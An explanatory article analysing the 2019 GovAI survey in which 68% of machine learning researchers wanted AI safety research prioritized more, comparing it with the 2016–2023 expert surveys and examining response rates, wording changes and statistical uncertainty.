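# The 2019 GovAI survey finding that machine learning researchers want AI safety research prioritized more

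## What was the 2019 survey, and who answered it?

In September and October 2019, a team led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of those who answered a question about AI safety research, 68% said it should be prioritized more than it was at the time. In a similar 2016 survey, which defined AI safety research differently, just under half said the same.

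Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI safety research is, loosely, research meant to make AI systems safer, though the wording of the definition varies between surveys. The 68% comes from the priority question alone, which 284 people answered, with 193 choosing "more" or "much more". Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported the result in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper mostly about other topics, including which institutions researchers trust and whether they would work on weapons.

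### The team and its reasons

Six people wrote that paper: Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung, Lauren Kahn, Noemi Dreksler, Michael Horowitz and Allan Dafoe. By the time it came out, Zhang was in Cornell's government department, and Kahn and Horowitz were at Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy center. The other three were at GovAI. Dafoe, Zhang, Anderljung and Horowitz designed the study.

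According to GovAI, Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 while an associate professor at Oxford. In 2019 it was part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Surveys fitted GovAI's program, which in January 2019 included research on public opinion about advanced AI, alongside law, international security and the history of technology. Zhang and Dafoe had already surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI in 2018, and the team reused some of those questions to compare researchers with the public.

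The survey's funding sources included the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the Minerva Research Initiative (a US Defense Department program for social science) and an Open Philanthropy grant to Oxford for work on the global politics of AI. Open Philanthropy was also a large funder of AI safety research, which is relevant because the survey asked whether such research should be prioritized more.

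Zhang and colleagues argued that machine learning researchers' views on governance matter because people close to a technology can spot new risks early, build technical remedies and choose which employers to work for. They pointed to earlier communities of experts who had helped shape international norms on nuclear weapons and on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. They also had the recent example of Google, where more than 3,000 employees signed a petition in 2018 against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department computer vision project. Google did not renew the contract. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers had collected forecasts, such as the year in which machines would outdo people at some task, and few had covered what researchers thought anyone should do.

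The most direct predecessor was one of those forecasting surveys. Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Dafoe, Zhang and Owain Evans ran it between May 3 and June 28, 2016, and 352 authors from the 2015 editions of the same two conferences replied. It was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that the research project AI Impacts continued in 2022 and 2023. Its main subject was "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when that would happen and how good or bad the result would be for humanity, and answered a question about the priority of AI safety research. Dafoe and Zhang worked on both surveys, so the 2019 one is more a follow-up than an independent check on the first.

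### Sample and questionnaire

The team contacted two groups in 2019. The cross-sectional sample consisted of newly approached authors with papers at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the 2018 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The panel sample consisted of people who had answered an earlier survey in 2016.

Grace's team had picked ICML and NeurIPS because they were the two largest machine learning conferences that were widely cited and general in scope, and the 2019 team kept them so that the samples would match. Zhang and colleagues warned that this choice probably tilts the sample toward machine learning over other approaches to AI, and toward theoretical over applied work. Industry researchers who build products publish less at these conferences, so they may be underrepresented. In summaries of the survey, "AI researchers" therefore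 refers to people who had a paper accepted at one of these two selective conferences.

The team invited 3,030 people by email, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire between September 16 and October 13, 2019. The questionnaire took a median of 17.4 minutes, and a lottery gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. Several questions showed each person only a random selection of items, such as five of 13 governance problems. This kept the questionnaire short but meant fewer answers per item.

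The team also pre-registered its analysis by filing a plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. This makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report whichever gives the most striking result. Zhang and colleagues published breakdowns by group but not individual responses, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis person by person. The team had promised respondents privacy, and in such a small professional community, a few details about country, employer and citations could identify someone.

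### Three papers, two sets of numbers

Three papers report results from the survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes the question about how much to prioritize AI safety research. The team posted it as a preprint on May 5, 2021, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version that August. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues repeated its main results, including the 68% figure, in an extended abstract for a 2022 AI conference. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) covers the questions about where researchers would like to live and work.

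Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues published the forecasts last, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports when respondents expected human-level AI and what they thought its effects would be. The main text does not report the priority question, and the supplement refers readers to the two 2021 papers for the rest of the survey. The team also tested whether respondents' familiarity with AI safety predicted how soon they expected human-level AI, and found no clear link.

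The forecasting paper matters for the 68% figure because its description of the survey differs from the ethics paper's. In the ethics paper, 524 is the number of replies from everyone contacted, including the 2016 respondents. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues give 524 as the number of replies from the cross-sectional sample alone (20% of 2,652 people) and count another 84 from the panel sample (24% of 352 people).

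The invitation counts nearly agree, since 2,652 and 352 make 3,004, which is 26 short of 3,030. The reply counts cannot both be right. If the 524 include the 84 panel members, then 440 newly contacted authors replied, or just under 17% of them. If the 524 are all newly contacted authors, the total is 608, or about 20% of everyone approached. The arithmetic in the forecasting paper fits the second reading better, because its authors subtract 228 people with missing or unusable forecasts from the 524 and are left with 296, all from the 2018 conferences. On either reading, about four out of five people did not reply.

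Zhang and colleagues explain in the forecasting paper that a technical error left some questions out of the survey sent to part of the cross-sectional sample. Respondents completed a corrected version between March 10 and 14, 2020. The methods section of the ethics paper gives only the autumn dates. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the missing questions, so it is unclear whether the priority question was one of them, or whether some answers to it date from March 2020.

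### Respondents and non-respondents

Respondents worked or studied in 27 countries. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted 209 in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom, 25 in France, 22 each in Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and 21 in China. They had no country on record for 72 people. US residents made up about 46% of those whose location was known, and residents of China under 5%. Residence understates how many respondents had ties to Asia, since 39% had taken their first degree there.

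With a response rate this low, the obvious worry is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who do not. The team could not ask non-respondents for their opinions. It could look them up, and did so for a random sample of 446, using information that was public online. Zhang and colleagues set the results beside the same facts about respondents:

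| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Works in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Works in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Currently enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Male | 91% | 89% |
| First degree from Asia | 39% | 43% |
| Works in North America | 54% | 59% |
| Works in Asia | 12% | 12% |

The h-index, a rough measure of a researcher's output and influence, is the largest number *h* for which the person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. For example, someone with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. Papers take years to gather citations, so the h-index rises with a researcher's age as well as their influence. The shares for academia and industry add up to more than 100% because some people work in both.

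Respondents were more junior on average than non-respondents and more often academic. The differences in h-index, academic employment and PhD enrollment remained statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. When the team held the other traits fixed in a regression, a lower h-index and an academic job were still associated with replying, but PhD enrollment was not, presumably because students have low h-indexes and work at universities. The differences in gender and region were small. People working in Asia made up the same share of respondents and non-respondents, which suggests that the low number of respondents in China has more to do with where conference authors worked than with who chose to reply.

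Zhang and colleagues saw no "evidence of concerning levels of response bias". They added that their survey had more respondents, a higher response rate and wider global coverage than the other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed. That is a fair defense of the survey relative to the others, but its sample could still be biased. The check for response bias covered only traits that a personal web page or citation database would show, such as job, country and h-index. Researchers who match on those traits may differ a good deal in how much they care about AI governance, and those who care more seem more likely to spend 17 minutes on a questionnaire about it. The check can't confirm or rule out that kind of bias.

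The 84 members of the panel sample had chosen to respond twice, in 2016 and again in 2019. Only 14% of them had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of the 2016 respondents who did not reply in 2019, although no single trait predicted a reply when the team considered all the traits together. To compare HLMI forecasts over time, the team could match 49 of the 84 to their 2016 answers.

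## What exactly were researchers asked, and what did they answer?

The AI safety section of the questionnaire had a short introduction, a question about familiarity and then the priority question. Before this section, respondents rated the importance of several problems in AI governance, such as privacy, autonomous weapons and hiring bias, and how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Thinking about harms first may have made some people more likely to favor safety research. As far as the published questionnaire shows, everyone saw the sections in the same order, so there is no way to tell from the results whether the order affected their answers.

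### The definition and the two questions

The introduction described AI safety research as work to make AI "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions." It gave three examples:

- making AI algorithms interpretable, so that people can understand how they work
- making systems robust to distributional shifts (when the data a system meets in use differ from the data it learned from) and to adversarial inputs (which someone has designed to cause mistakes)
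- making sure that a system does what its operator truly intends

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that this definition is broad. Someone could work on interpretability or adversarial inputs just to make a product more reliable, and the introduction does not mention catastrophes or far more capable future systems. The team had rewritten the 2016 survey's definition after consulting machine learning researchers who worked on AI safety.

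Respondents then rated their familiarity with AI safety research on a slider from 0 to 4. The instructions explained only the two ends, giving hearing of the concept for the first time as an example of 0 and having worked on the topic as an example of 4.

The next question was "How much should AI safety research be prioritized" relative to today. It gave the tech industry, the academic field and governments as examples of who might do the prioritizing. Respondents gave one answer covering all of them, so a person who wanted more from companies but less from governments could not say so.

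### The answers

The team recorded 284 responses to the priority question and scored them from -2 to 2:

| Answer | Score | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | -2 | 4 | 1.4% |
| Less | -1 | 11 | 3.9% |
| About the same | 0 | 68 | 23.9% |
| More | 1 | 109 | 38.4% |
| Much more | 2 | 84 | 29.6% |
| I don't know | none | 8 | 2.8% |

The 193 people who chose "more" or "much more" are 68% of the 284 who answered this question. The team has no answer to it from the other 240 of the survey's 524 respondents. Leaving out the eight people who chose "I don't know" raises the figure to 69.9%.

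Very few people wanted less safety research. Only 15 chose "less" or "much less," so the main alternative to wanting more was being content with the current level. The average score among the 276 people who gave an opinion was just short of "more":

(84 × 2 + 109 × 1 + 68 × 0 − 11 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 276 = 258 / 276 ≈ 0.93

### Why only 284 people?

Probably only 284 people saw the priority question and the familiarity slider just before it. Nobody left the priority question blank, and only one person skipped the slider. Dropout can't explain the low number, because more people answered questions both earlier and later in the survey. Earlier, 430 people rated the governance problems and 434 rated their trust in organizations. Later, the team recorded 453 people for a question about Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, of whom 23 left it blank, and 373 for a question about reviewing research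 before publication.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and its appendix don't explain this. The team may have shown the safety questions to a random part of the sample to save time, as it did with individual items elsewhere in the survey. Or the cause may be the missing-questions error that Zhang and colleagues corrected in March 2020.

If the team chose the 284 respondents at random, they should resemble the other respondents apart from chance differences. If an error decided who saw the question, the two groups might differ, for example because the error affected authors from one conference more than the other.

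### Margin of error and non-response

With 284 answers, chance alone could move the result by several points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 284) ≈ 0.054

The margin of error is about 5.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 63% to 73%. This assumes the 284 respondents are a random sample of the researchers they represent, so it excludes any non-response bias, which could be much larger.

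A simple calculation shows how large it would have to be to overturn the majority. Suppose that the 284 are typical of all 524 respondents, so that 68% of the 17% who replied wanted more priority for safety research. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who agree, support among everyone contacted is exactly half when:

0.17 × 0.68 + 0.83 × *x* = 0.5

Solving this gives an *x* of about 0.46, so a majority of the 3,030 people contacted would want AI safety research prioritized more if at least about 46% of the non-respondents agreed. Dropping the assumption about the 284 and counting only the 193 people known to be in favor raises the threshold to 48% of everyone else on the list.

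Non-respondents would have to be about 22 points less supportive than respondents for the majority to disappear. A gap that size is possible, but it would require a strong link between people's views on safety research and their willingness to fill in the survey. The 68% figure is more sensitive to non-response. If non-respondents were 10 points less supportive, support among everyone contacted would be about 60%.

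### Familiarity with AI safety research

Most respondents placed themselves in the middle of the familiarity scale. Eight people chose 0, 71 chose 1, 90 chose 2, 72 chose 3 and 42 chose 4, for an average of 2.2. The 42 people who chose 4, about 15%, are not necessarily specialists in AI safety, because under the survey's definition a researcher who had studied adversarial inputs could reasonably choose 4. Respondents with a first degree from the United States rated themselves higher on average (2.5) than those with one from China (2.0). Academics and industry researchers rated themselves about equally.

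Researchers who knew more about safety research were slightly more likely to want it prioritized more. In a linear regression, each extra point of familiarity went with an average increase of 0.100 points on the priority scale. The estimated average priority score rose from 0.71 at the bottom of the familiarity scale to 1.11 at the top. Familiarity accounted for less than 2% of the variation in priority scores.

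Even that small effect is uncertain. The estimate was about twice its standard error of 0.049 (a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample), which is usually just enough to pass the conventional 5% test of statistical significance. But the team tested many relationships at once, and some will pass by chance. It therefore applied the Holm method, which sets a stricter threshold for the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The link with familiarity was not significant after this correction. The coefficient fell to 0.086 when the team accounted for gender, region and workplace.

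Researchers who already knew about AI safety may have been keener to answer the survey, but familiarity was only weakly linked to priority scores. If non-respondents were a full point less familiar with the subject, the regression would predict an average priority score of 0.83 for them instead of 0.93. This is only mildly reassuring, because a researcher can know the field well without thinking it important.

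### Gender, workplace and region

Gender was the only background trait the team examined that was significantly associated with answers to the priority question. With region, workplace and familiarity held fixed, men scored 0.48 points lower than respondents who identified as female or other, about half the distance between "about the same" and "more." The comparison group probably had only about 25 people, since 91% of respondents to the survey were men. The regression as a whole was not significant after correction.

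Men also rated the governance problems as less important, by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which gives some support to the gender gap. The gap is unlikely to have distorted the 68% figure, because men made up almost the same share of respondents and non-respondents.

The team found no significant difference by workplace. Compared with people who worked in neither academia nor industry, academics scored 0.15 points lower and industry researchers 0.16 points lower. Because these two groups scored so similarly, the surplus of academics among respondents should make little difference to the result.

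The regional differences were not significant either, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that researchers everywhere agreed. For example, people working in the United States scored 0.07 points higher than those working in Asia, with a standard error of 0.34. That estimate is compatible with a true difference of half a point in either direction.

The team left h-index and career stage out of these regressions, so the results can't show whether senior researchers, who were less likely to reply, held different views about safety research.

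### Support for pre-publication review

Near the end of the questionnaire, the team asked about pre-publication review, which means discussing a paper's ethical implications before it comes out. The topic was current in 2019, when OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of malicious use.

The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the possible harms of work that has some chance of adverse impacts. The lead and senior authors had to take part, and the discussion had to last at least an hour and be able to change real decisions, such as whether to publish parts of the research. Respondents then said whether machine learning research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practice this kind of review, after being told to take into account its cost, for instance in researchers' time. The question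 about prioritizing AI safety research did not tell them to consider cost.

Of the 373 people who answered, 76 strongly agreed and 147 somewhat agreed. The team reports this as 59% support, which is the sum of two rounded percentages; the counts give just under 60%. Another 72 people somewhat disagreed, 54 strongly disagreed and 24 did not know. About a third of respondents were opposed, a much larger share than on the priority question.

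People who wanted safety research prioritized more also tended to support review more. Each step up the priority scale was associated with about 0.26 points more support on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so someone who answered "much more" would be expected to score about half a point higher than someone who answered "about the same." Familiarity with safety research had a separate, smaller association with support for review. Both associations remained significant after correction. The analysis of all three questions included 257 people.

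This suggests that answers to the priority question at least partly reflect a wider view about managing the risks of AI research, though a general tendency to approve of responsible-sounding proposals could produce the same pattern. The team also asked how openly researchers should share materials such as code, training data and trained models, and found no significant link between those answers and answers to the priority question.

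## Did support rise after 2016, or did the question change?

Support for AI safety research rose after 2016, but the 2019 survey is weak evidence of when. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues reported that 68% of respondents wanted the research prioritized more, compared with 47% in the 2016 survey. They called the difference "significant growth" but warned that the surveys' different definitions of AI safety research might account for it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* later repeated the 2016 question with its definition unchanged, and 69% of respondents wanted more priority. The new definition therefore doesn't explain the rise between 2016 and 2022, though it might explain the one reported in 2019.

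### The 2016 result

Different publications put the 2016 figure at 47%, 48% or 49%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the original report on the survey, gives 48% in its main text, with 12% wanting less. Its supplementary table lists 35% for "more" and 12% for "much more", which add up to 47%, and 11% for the two "less" answers combined. Rounding could explain these differences. For example, 35.4% and 12.4% round to 35% and 12%, but their sum, 47.8%, rounds to 48%. The 47% in the 2019 survey's paper matches the sum of the rounded figures.

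The 49% comes from AI Impacts' 2022 page, and rounding can't explain it. On that page, the 2016 share answering "about the same" is 38% instead of 41%, "less" is 8% instead of 6%, and "much more" is 14% instead of 12%. AI Impacts doesn't give a reason, but it may have counted a slightly different set of responses or cleaned the data differently. The two-point difference is small compared with the rise of about 20 points.

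The 2017 paper doesn't give the number of people who answered this question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the later surveys, puts it at 167 of the survey's 352 respondents. The 2016 team gave each person a random subset of the questions to keep the survey short. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the priority question and a set of questions about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell are both labeled "6 of 7". Each respondent probably saw one or the other, which would explain why just under half answered the priority question.

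### Two definitions of AI safety research

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the original wording. AI safety research meant AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. It did not include reductions in risk that would come anyway from making systems more capable. The 2019 definition had no such restriction, and other parts of the question changed too:

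| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Research aimed mainly at reducing risks, not at improving capabilities | Research on making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions |
| Examples | Interpretability for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification; policy research on the public benefits of AI | Interpretability; robustness to distributional shifts and adversarial inputs; alignment with the operator's true intentions |
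| Who would do the prioritizing | Society | The tech industry, the academic field and governments, as examples |
| "I don't know" option | No | Yes |
| Earlier questions | HLMI and its effects, including possible human extinction | Problems in AI governance and trust in organizations |

Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

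A machine learning researcher could find the 2019 definition easier to endorse because much of the work it covered also makes products more reliable. Someone could want more safety research in this sense without wanting any effort to move away from capabilities. Some respondents would also have been working on interpretability or adversarial inputs, and few people think their own subject gets too much attention. Policy research, by contrast, is outside most machine learning researchers' work.

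The 2016 definition also named long-term existential risk, which many researchers at the time considered a low priority. Russell had argued that a highly capable system could do great harm in pursuing a badly chosen objective. In the 2016 survey, 30% of those who answered said that this was not a real problem or not an important one, and 63% said that working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Some respondents to the priority question presumably agreed, and the mention of existential risk may have made them less likely to support prioritizing safety research.

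The 2019 definition could also have lowered support. It covered popular topics, and a researcher who thought those topics already had enough attention could choose "about the same". The new wording seems more likely to have raised support than lowered it, but this is a judgment about how people read the question. Measuring the effect would require randomly assigning the two definitions within one sample, and the 2019 survey used only the new one.

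### Could chance or different respondents explain the gap?

Chance is a poor explanation. About 82 of the 167 people in 2016 wanted more priority for safety research, compared with 193 of 284 in 2019. A two-proportion test divides the gap between the two shares by its standard error, using the combined share of 61%:

(0.680 − 0.491) / √(0.61 × 0.39 × (1/167 + 1/284)) ≈ 4.0

If support had been the same in both years, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 10,000 pairs of random samples. The 95% range for the increase is about 10 to 28 percentage points. Using 47% for 2016 makes the gap slightly larger.

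The test treats both groups as independent random samples. A few people may have answered in both years, which should have little effect on the result. More importantly, the test can't distinguish a change in opinion from a change in the question's wording or in who answered.

The respondents had changed somewhat. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 conferences, while the 2019 team contacted more than 2,600 new people from the 2018 conferences. The share working in industry rose from 21% to 35%, and among those whose undergraduate university was known, the share with a first degree from Asia rose from about 33% to 39%. The shift toward industry is unlikely to matter much, because academics and industry researchers gave nearly identical answers to the priority question in 2019. The estimates by region are less precise, but a six-point shift in the sample could explain only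 a small part of a 19-point rise.

Non-response bias could explain the gap only if it had changed between the surveys, since equal biases would largely cancel out in the comparison. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2019, and both samples leaned toward junior researchers. Grace and colleagues found that the 2016 respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had fewer citations. The 2016 team kept the survey's subject out of its invitation email to avoid attracting people with strong views.

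Newcomers may still have differed from established researchers in ways that neither team measured. If newcomers cared more about safety, support could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The field's opinion would still have changed, but the rise would not be evidence that arguments or events had persuaded the people who answered in 2016.

The panel sample would have been the most direct check on changed minds, because its members answered both surveys. However, the AI safety tables in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* give no separate result for them. There may have been too few to be useful. Only 47% of the 2016 respondents answered the priority question, and about 54% of the 2019 respondents did. If chance decided who saw it each time, about 22 of the 84 panel members would have answered it in both years:

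84 × (167/352) × (284/524) ≈ 22

A group that small could reveal only a large shift, and its members would have seen different definitions in the two years. In 2022, AI Impacts planned a better comparison by inviting everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and repeating the questions they had received. Its page on the 2022 survey doesn't include results from that group.

### The same question in 2022 and 2023

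For the main 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 738 responses (17%). The priority question had the same definition, examples and answer options as in 2016, and 263 people answered it. The table below compares their answers with those from the earlier surveys. It leaves out the eight people who chose "I don't know" in 2019, since the other surveys didn't have that option.

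| Answer | 2016 | 2019 (new definition) | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 25% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 39% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| Number of people | 167 | 276 | 263 |

The rounded 2022 figures for "more" and "much more" add up to 68%, the total in the 2025 article, while AI Impacts gives 69%. With either total, the increase since 2016 is about four times its standard error, much like the increase between 2016 and 2019. The share answering "about the same" fell by 18 points, the share answering "much more" rose by 19, and the other shares changed little.

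Answers about Russell's argument moved in the same direction. In 2016, 39% of those asked said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 58% in 2022. The questions about it had not changed either, so the new definition of AI safety research can't explain this rise. As with the priority question, though, most of the respondents were different people.

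AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses. Of the 1,329 people who answered the priority question, far more than in any earlier round, 70% wanted safety research prioritized more. AI Impacts had widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

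Support rose by only a point or two between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out and AI risk became a prominent public issue during that time. Researchers' views may still have changed, because the question asks about priority relative to the present. If safety research had gained attention in the meantime, the same answer would mean wanting a higher level than before. The 2025 article covers no survey round after 2023.

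### How much had changed by 2019?

AI Impacts has said that much of the 2019 survey's data is not directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 results, because Zhang's team "reworded or altered many questions", including the definition of HLMI. It did not single out the priority question, but the objection clearly applies to it.

AI Impacts had reason to worry about wording. In 2016, the average forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. When the team asked other respondents about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the answer was 122 years. Forecasts of distant events may be unusually sensitive to wording because people have little to base them on. Opinions about research priorities could be less sensitive.

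An experiment in the 2023 survey tested a small change to the priority question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 article, describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the question. One had the four examples of safety research from 2016, and the other added a fifth, about methods to identify, measure and reduce bias in AI models. If concern about fairness was a common reason to support safety research, the extra example might have raised support.

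The example made no significant difference to people's answers. The two groups' averages differed by 0.03 standard deviations, and if the example had no effect, random assignment would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time (p = 0.564). With 1,329 people, the experiment could rule out a difference of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. The average rose by more than that between 2016 and 2019, from roughly 0.45 to 0.93 on the scale from -2 to 2, or about half a standard deviation.

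This shows that researchers' answers don't shift with every change of wording, but the 2019 team had changed much more. The 2023 experiment tested the effect of adding a fifth item to the list of examples. Both versions kept the 2016 definition, which contrasted reducing risks with improving capabilities, and the example of existential risk. The 2019 team replaced the definition and dropped existential risk, formal verification and policy research from the examples. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence about whether those larger changes affected answers.

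The 2019 definition may have lowered the share of respondents who wanted less safety research. That share was 13% in 2016 and 11% in 2022, both under the 2016 definition, but 5% in 2019 under the new one. This would make sense if the new wording gave skeptics less to object to. The gap between 2019 and 2022 is about 2.4 times its standard error, which would be fairly strong evidence if someone had predicted it in advance. The evidence is weaker because the pattern was noticed afterward, and a different mix of respondents could also have produced it.

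If support under the 2016 definition had risen steadily from 49% in mid-2016 to 69% in mid-2022, it would have been about 60% in autumn 2019. The new definition would then account for around eight points of the 68%. But the rise may not have been steady. Support could have reached its 2022 level by 2019, in which case the wording made no difference, or most of the rise could have come after the 2019 survey.

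## What does wanting more priority for safety research tell us?

In 2019, 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted AI safety research prioritized more. We can't tell from their answers how much more they wanted or what they would have given up for it. Other survey results suggest that many of them had reasons besides fear of a catastrophe.

### No budget and no trade-off

Giving one thing more priority normally means giving something else less, but respondents did not have to choose what should get less. The question did not mention money, researchers' time or slower progress elsewhere. Someone who wanted new grants for safety work but no cuts to their own field could answer "more", and so could someone who wanted half of all AI funding to go to safety. The team did not define "much more" either, so one person's "more" could be a bigger increase than another's "much more".

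The ESPAI version of the question has the same gap, and no published survey of AI researchers appears to have asked what share of the field's money or effort should go to safety. *Expert Survey*, a study of research priorities in AI safety and security, asked 53 experts about the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. Their answers could help a funder divide a budget but not decide its size. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked how government funding should change for areas such as health care, education and military AI. Their question specifies who would pay, but the answers are still relative to current funding.

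### The moving baseline

Respondents compared the level of priority they wanted for safety research with the level "today". If safety research grew and their preferences stayed fixed, fewer people would answer "more". If the percentage answering "more" holds steady during such growth, respondents want a higher level than before.

A 2026 count of conference papers gives a rough idea of how far the baseline has moved. It covers every paper accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and a third large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR):

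| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning work on misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The boundaries between these classes are fuzzy, and a model given only the title and abstract will sometimes choose the wrong one. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

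The safety class is narrower than the 2019 survey's definition, which covered any work on interpretability or robustness. Some papers that respondents would have considered safety research probably fell under reliability and explainability, so the 0.3% likely understates what they had in mind. The trend is more useful than the figure itself because the same method applies to every year.

A researcher who thinks 1.2% of papers should be about safety would have answered "more" in 2022, when the share by this count was 1.0%, and "less" in 2023, when it was 1.5%. Yet support in ESPAI did not fall between those years. About 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted more priority for safety research, even though its level by this count was about 1.6 times the 2022 level.

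The baseline has risen much further since, to over five times its 2023 level. If a survey today found 70% support again, those respondents would be asking for more than this higher level. A fall to 50% would not necessarily mean that researchers cared less, since some might already have got the increase they wanted.

This reasoning assumes that respondents know roughly how much safety research there is, and many may not. Some may also judge whether there is enough by the size of the risks. They would want more as AI systems became more capable, so safety research could grow quickly and still never reach the level they want.

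### Fear of catastrophe

Support for safety research was about 20 points higher in 2019 than in 2016, although researchers thought a catastrophe less likely. Both teams asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". According to Zhang and colleagues, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019. If fear of catastrophe drove support for safety research, support should have been higher when researchers thought a catastrophe more likely.

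The fall from 5% to 2% may not reflect a real change in outlook. When Zhang and colleagues combined the five probabilities into one score, with 0 for a neutral outcome and 1 for "on balance good", the average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the 2019 respondents also saw a different definition of HLMI. Still, pessimism did not rise along with support.

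Later surveys fit this pattern. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in both 2022 and 2023, the same as in 2016, although support for safety research had risen by about 20 percentage points since then. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while support for safety research stayed about the same.

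Despite these figures, fear of catastrophe may still be part of why researchers want more safety research. A 2% chance of human extinction would be reason enough for many people, and 58% of the 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A better test would check whether the respondents who gave higher probabilities were also more likely to want more safety research, which group medians can't show.

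The 2019 survey has another clue. The team asked how important it was, over the next 10 years, for tech companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully. Ratings ran from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"), and each average comes from between 147 and 179 people. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* sets their ratings beside those of the American public in 2018:

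| Issue | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical AI system failures | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| Cyberattacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
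| Safe, trustworthy AI aligned with human values | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

Making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" ranked tenth among researchers. Its average score was significantly lower than that of critical system failures, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The examples given of such failures were a multi-day power outage and a trillion-dollar market crash.

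Researchers therefore worried about disasters, but they gave higher ratings to concrete failures than to the general aim of alignment. The safety of autonomous vehicles, another concrete problem, came second. Some may have thought alignment important but rated it lower because they doubted that companies and governments could do much about it. Alignment's average of 2.35 was still above "somewhat important", but respondents did not have to choose between issues, and all the others except US-China competition also averaged above that level.

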